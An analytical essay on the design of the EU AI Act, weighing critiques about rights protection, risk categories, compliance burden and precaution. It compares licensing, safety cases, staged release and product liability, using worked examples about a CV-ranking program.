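Compute has a practical advantage over claims about capabilities or safeguards because an outsider could check it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. A training run of 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about a month if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second. A run of that size leaves electricity bills and hardware records, just as PIP's purchases of gel for its implants should have left invoices.

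## The debate over the Act's design

Electricity bills and hardware records could confirm what a company declares about its computing, but much of the criticism of the AI Act concerns what companies must declare in the first place and who checks it. Some critics doubt that a product law can protect people's rights, while others think the Act covers too many systems or the wrong ones. None of these critics has a complete solution for harms that nobody can foresee.

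### Product safety law and fundamental rights

The EU has no general power to harmonise national law on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on Article 114 of its treaty, which lets it remove barriers to trade between member states. Ebers thinks such a law is very likely to fail to protect rights because its primary goal is to open markets. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and rights protection that can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions.

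As IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* explains, product rules settle in advance what a manufacturer must do, whereas the content of a right emerges later, through legal cases about particular people. Before a toy goes on sale, an inspector can know how small its detachable parts may be. But whether a hospital may mark down nurses who took a career break depends on who takes such breaks and how much recent practice the job needs, and those facts may only come out when a nurse sues.

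*The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter by Smuha and Karen Yeung (Smuha, 2025), gives the fullest version of the rights critique. They welcome the requirements on data, accuracy and oversight, but argue that these mainly ensure that a system performs as its provider says it will. A program can rank CVs exactly as described and still discriminate. They also doubt that general technical standards can capture rights that depend so much on context.

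The Act contains one instrument that is closer to rights law. Certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. A public hospital that uses a program to rank nurses' applications would have to do this, but an ordinary retailer using the same program would not. Smuha and Yeung expect the assessment to become a box-ticking exercise, partly because the Act provides for an automated tool to help deployers complete it "in a simplified manner".

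Oxford Law Blogs (2025) replies that the Act is a set of administrative tools for coordinating 27 legal orders, not a bill of rights, and that its language of rights is mostly decoration. This fairly answers the charge that the Act has failed by its own aims, and equality and data protection law still apply alongside it. But if this reading is right, so is the critics' practical point that an applicant would be mistaken to take the CE mark as proof that a program respected her rights.

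Gasiola and colleagues defend the combination more directly. They reconstruct the Act's approach in two steps. Legislators first weigh the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose, which is why emotion recognition at work is generally illegal but only high-risk when it serves a medical purpose. Legislators then decide whether to avoid the remaining risk with a ban, reduce it with requirements or accept it, considering the burden on companies and regulators.

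Courts also weigh rights against other interests, so balancing is less foreign to rights law than Ebers implies in treating conduct as simply legal or illegal. Balancing works for rights that the law allows governments to limit, such as privacy, but not for human dignity, which the Commission's expert group called absolute and beyond balancing. It also explains the legislators' choices better than it guides a software firm that has to decide how much discrimination is acceptable in a particular product.

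Court cases should eventually provide evidence about whether the critics are right about the Act's design. They are right if judges keep finding unlawful discrimination in programs whose providers honestly met every requirement. If the unlawful programs mostly come from providers that skipped the requirements, the problem is enforcement.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that more of them would use it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, found that the 2021 proposal treated a system as trustworthy once somebody had judged its risks acceptable. They consider this a mistake because they think trustworthiness requires continuing controls, communication and accountability, and depends on the institution that uses the system as well as on the technology.

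Their examples come from the public sector. In the Netherlands, a system that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods drew widespread criticism and is no longer in operation. A good accuracy score would not have given the residents a reason to trust an agency that had singled them out. People often have to deal with a welfare office even if they distrust it, whereas they can choose not to buy a toy.

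Laux and colleagues add that the proposal gave no defined role to the people a system makes decisions about. Experts, mostly working for the provider, judge which risks those people should accept. Research has found that trust in institutions is correlated with acceptance of risk, but it is less clear which causes which. If trust comes first, the public has to trust the Act before the Act can create any trust in AI.

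*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more sympathetically, treating the CE mark as a rule of thumb. Nobody can inspect every system personally, so people rely on a mark that regulators oversee. Most of us use lifts on this basis, but marked lifts have a long safety record, which marked AI systems don't have yet.

The final Act partly answers the objection by requiring monitoring after release, but applicants still have no say in what counts as acceptable. Once marked programs are in use, researchers could test whether the mark makes people trust them more and whether the programs fail less often, because a mark that increased trust without reducing failures would mislead people.

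### Is the Act truly risk-based?

Ebers agrees that regulation should follow risk but argues that the Act's categories often don't. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to self-driving cars, but a tool that finds duplicates in a dataset can fall under Annex III and then needs an exemption. A care robot that talks to elderly people may not be subject to the requirements if it isn't legally a medical device, even though it could affect their mental health.

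Ebers also finds little evidence behind the lists. In 2021 the Commission admitted that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, and its proposal sometimes departed from what respondents wanted. Parliament and the Council then added categories with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the lists are a largely arbitrary political compromise. He argues that France and Germany also strongly influenced the compute threshold by lobbying to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

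Ebers argues that the Act's lists also neglect the benefits of AI. Not using a good system can do harm too, such as when a doctor misses a tumour that a program would have found. He wants the Commission to weigh benefits as a separate criterion when it revises the high-risk list, instead of treating them as one factor among many.

The industry association CCIA Europe confirms in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) that it commissioned the study, and warns other countries against copying the Act without careful consideration. Ebers is more optimistic, and thinks the Commission can fix most of the problems through guidelines and its existing powers to amend the lists.

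Some experts defend the law as it stands. Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, calls it "rock-solid", although she advised on it from its earliest stages and so has a stake in its reputation. A stronger defence is that companies can predict how fixed rules will apply to them. Ebers's own analysis also supports such rules, because he acknowledges that risk-based regulation struggles with unquantifiable and unknown risks and usually needs other rules alongside it. A regulator that needs evidence of harm before it classifies a system will respond late to any harm that nobody has measured.

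A rough calculation shows when a fixed list is worth its cost. Suppose a list covers 1,000 systems, of which 300 are dangerous. Complying costs €200,000 per system, and prevents €5 million of harm if the system is dangerous. The list then wastes 700 × €200,000 = €140 million on harmless systems. A case-by-case test avoids this waste but lets some dangerous systems through. If it misses a share m of them, the loss is:

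m × 300 × €5 million = m × €1.5 billion

The fixed list is cheaper overall once m exceeds about 9 percent, even if the individual tests cost nothing. These figures are invented, but regulators could find the real value of m for at least some systems. Providers that exempt themselves from Annex III must register, so an authority could examine a random sample of exempted systems and count how many are dangerous.

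Ebers's argument is stronger when people already understand the harm. If experience shows that a listed use almost never hurts anyone, keeping it on the list protects almost nobody, and the Commission should use its power to remove it.

### Burden and scope

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that companies find the EU's wider simplification drive slow, costly and complicated, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. The companies were talking about roughly a dozen legislative packages, in fields from chemicals to defence, so their complaints are only loosely about AI.

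Both objections to the Omnibus have some basis. Raposo is right that most of the high-risk requirements survived, so a firm designing a new product mainly gains more time to comply. But people assessed using high-risk systems lose protection during the delay, and the exemption for older systems can extend that loss well beyond 2027.

For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. Most people they spoke to supported the Act's aims. Companies complained about overlapping laws, repeated paperwork and unclear responsibilities, and some interviewees described firms avoiding high-risk products and even "calculated non-compliance". Some participants saw compliance as a competitive advantage. Civil society groups warned that simplification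 must not weaken protection, especially against biometric surveillance.

The study shows what kinds of problem organisations expect, but 15 interviews can't show how common each one is. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, which may have influenced who took part. No company had yet put a high-risk system through the full procedure, so the participants were partly describing their fears. Cost records from the first year of compliance would be much better evidence if researchers compared them with the failures that compliance prevented.

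Hacker and colleagues recommend moving from horizontal law, which sets the same rules for AI in every field, towards sectoral law. They would apply the Act's requirements to more products through each sector's own legislation, as is already done for cars and aircraft. They also propose a separate EU law on AI in employment, which would presumably cover CV-ranking programs.

Sectoral rules can be more exact than the Act. A medical regulator knows how harmful a missed diagnosis is and can set a minimum detection rate, whereas the Act can only require "appropriate" accuracy. Sectoral rules also reduce duplication. Ebers points out that the Act and the Machinery Regulation both require human oversight and record-keeping but differ in the details. The Omnibus addressed that overlap by moving machinery to the sectoral route. Medical device makers still have to reconcile two laws that define terms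 such as "putting into service" differently.

The case for horizontal law is strongest where no suitable sectoral law exists. Recruitment software had no product safety law before the Act, and applicants would lose protection if the EU removed the general rules before replacing them. A horizontal regulator is also better placed to notice when the same language model is causing problems in hospitals, banks and schools. After August 2028, people will be able to see whether the sectoral rules for machinery prevent as many failures as the general requirements do for lifts and toys, and at what cost.

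### What precaution would require

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a serious possible harm before science has established how likely it is. EU law has long applied it to health and the environment. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Alpharma v Council*, a case about antibiotics in animal feed, which scientists had suspected of causing harm since 1965. In 2002 the court upheld the EU's ban on the antibiotics, ruling that the authorities did not have to wait for full proof of the danger but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

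Under that test, the principle covers uncertainty but gives little help with ignorance. It could justify restrictions on a CV-ranking program known to misread unusual layouts at an unknown rate, but it could not easily justify banning the program on the grounds that it might have a fault nobody has described.

The Act takes a precautionary approach in only a few places. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* identifies the outright bans as one. The Commission's expert group had wanted precaution for all AI that threatened substantial harm, but Smuha and Yeung report that the Commission ignored this in its 2020 White Paper. They call the Act's treatment of high-risk systems "permissive rather than precautionary", because a provider can usually start selling them without anyone's approval.

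A precautionary authority can cap a system's use instead of banning it. In the earlier example, the firm knew only that its program wrongly rejected between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 applicants, and it had set a limit of 500 such rejections a year. If recruiters catch 80 percent of the errors, the worst case is 1 wrongful rejection in 500 applications. The authority could therefore let the program handle up to 250,000 applications a year until the firm had better data. If recruiters might catch only 20 percent, the cap would fall to 62,500.

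Restrictions can also cause harm. Human recruiters reject good applicants too, and if they do so more often than the program would in the worst case, the cap hurts the people it is meant to protect. An authority has to compare the program with what employers would otherwise use, and it may not know the error rate of that alternative either.

### Four ways to govern the unforeseen

Licensing, safety cases, staged release and liability divide the cost of missing knowledge differently:

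| Approach | Who has to prove what | Who pays when knowledge is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's self-assessment | The provider satisfies itself; an authority then needs a reason to investigate | Mostly the people harmed |
| Licensing | The provider must convince an authority before sale | The provider, which has to wait, and anyone who would have benefited |
| Safety case | The provider must support each step of an argument | The provider if a reviewer rejects the gaps; otherwise the people harmed |
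| Staged release | The provider must show good results before each expansion | The first people exposed, unless the provider compensates them |
| Product liability | The injured person, with some help from the court | The provider for covered harm, with exceptions; otherwise the injured person |

Under a licensing system, nobody may sell a product until a public authority approves it, as with medicines in the EU. Smuha and Yeung cite Larson and Jordan's comparison of toy recalls as evidence that independent checks before sale matter. American law requires third-party verification of toys, while European manufacturers can certify their own. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times as frequent in the EU as in the US.

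Recalls also depend on how hard authorities look for unsafe toys and how they count them, so the gap doesn't show that European toys were 9 times as dangerous. The American testers weren't a licensing authority, so the comparison supports outside testing more than it supports government approval.

Like a notified body, a licensing authority would help most with the program's unknown error rate and less with problems nobody anticipated. An examiner might think to ask about diplomas from closed nursing colleges, but could also share the developer's mistaken assumption, as American officials shared the manufacturer's when they approved the 737 MAX. Requiring a licence for every high-risk system would also create the queue that legislators chose self-assessment to avoid.

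A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For the CV-ranking program, it might look like this:

- **Main claim:** the program and its reviewers wrongly reject no more than 500 applicants a year.
- **First supporting claim:** the program makes at most 1,000 errors a year, based on tests with representative CVs.
- **Second supporting claim:** recruiters catch at least 80 percent of those errors, based on a trial with a normal workload.
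- **Assumption:** next year's CVs will resemble those in the tests.

A technical file can contain the same test results as a safety case without explaining why they show that the system is safe. In a safety case, the firm has to state that it relies on recruiters, so a reviewer can ask to see the trial. The safety case also shows what the firm has to monitor after release, since the argument no longer holds if CVs change.

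The weakness of a safety case is that its author sets out to prove that the system is safe and may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Smuha and Yeung cite the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, who warns that a safety case may be worthless if no independent regulator examines it.

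In a staged release, the provider starts with a small group and expands only if the results are good. This addresses the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but by the time people understand its effects, it may be too widespread to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the Act already handles the dilemma well, partly through real-world testing and regulatory sandboxes, where providers develop and test systems under an authority's supervision.

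Regulatory sandboxes are voluntary, and a firm that leaves one can immediately sell to employers throughout Europe. A provider in a sandbox remains liable for damage to others, but the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

Starting small limits the damage, but it only reveals faults that people can see. If the nursing fault affects 1 application in 5,000, a first stage of 20,000 applications harms about four nurses instead of 400. Four odd rejections are unlikely to alarm anyone, so the firm would probably expand on schedule. Starting small works better for a program that controls a machine, because people notice quickly when a machine injures someone.

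### Liability and its limits

Liability leaves the provider free to sell and makes it pay for harm afterwards. Burnat and Davidson find this attractive because ordinary fines depend on evidence that the vendor partly controls. With compensation tied to the harm itself, the vendor's position is roughly:

Expected cost = probability of harm × (fine × chance of detection + compensation)

Compensation gives the vendor a reason to prevent harm even if the chance of detection is zero, but in practice victims must also discover that they were harmed. Suppose the nursing fault costs 400 applicants a year €5,000 each, a total of €2 million. If only one in 100 discovers the fault and wins compensation, the vendor pays €20,000 a year, which gives it little reason to spend €2 million looking for such faults.

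The EU has just rewritten its main liability rules. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect whether or not it was careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive gives her several forms of help:

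- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

These rules could make the AI Act's paperwork more valuable, because the technical file may become evidence in court. But until the Act's high-risk requirements apply, in December 2027 or August 2028, a patient injured by a medical AI system can't rely on a breach of them to establish a defect, though she can rely on medical device law. If an authority ever set a maximum failure rate in advance, as Levy and Perl propose, courts would have a clearer benchmark.

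The most important provision for unforeseen harm is the development-risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The injured person then bears the loss. The test is demanding because it refers to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the firm knew. The defence would probably fail for the nursing fault, because the closed college's records existed and somebody could have checked them. Member states may restrict the defence for particular kinds of product.

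But the nurses would not get that far. The Directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover lost earnings without such damage, or discrimination by itself. In *Loopholes in EU AI Regulation*, Wachter criticises the EU's liability rules in general for concentrating on material harm and ignoring bias and financial loss. Many of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, mainly risk causing the kinds of harm that the Directive leaves out.

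A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of the gap. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to cover fault-based claims under national law, including discrimination claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

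Even that law would have required a nurse to prove that somebody was at fault. She now depends on national law, which varies. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the facts suggest discrimination, but the nursing fault may not count as discrimination.

A compensation fund could cover losses like hers without requiring her to prove fault. If providers paid €1 for each of the two million CVs the program reads in a year, the fund would collect €2 million, enough to cover the nurses' losses. Someone would still have to identify the nurses who were harmed. A flat charge would cost a careful firm as much as a careless one, so the fund would have to supplement liability rather than replace it.
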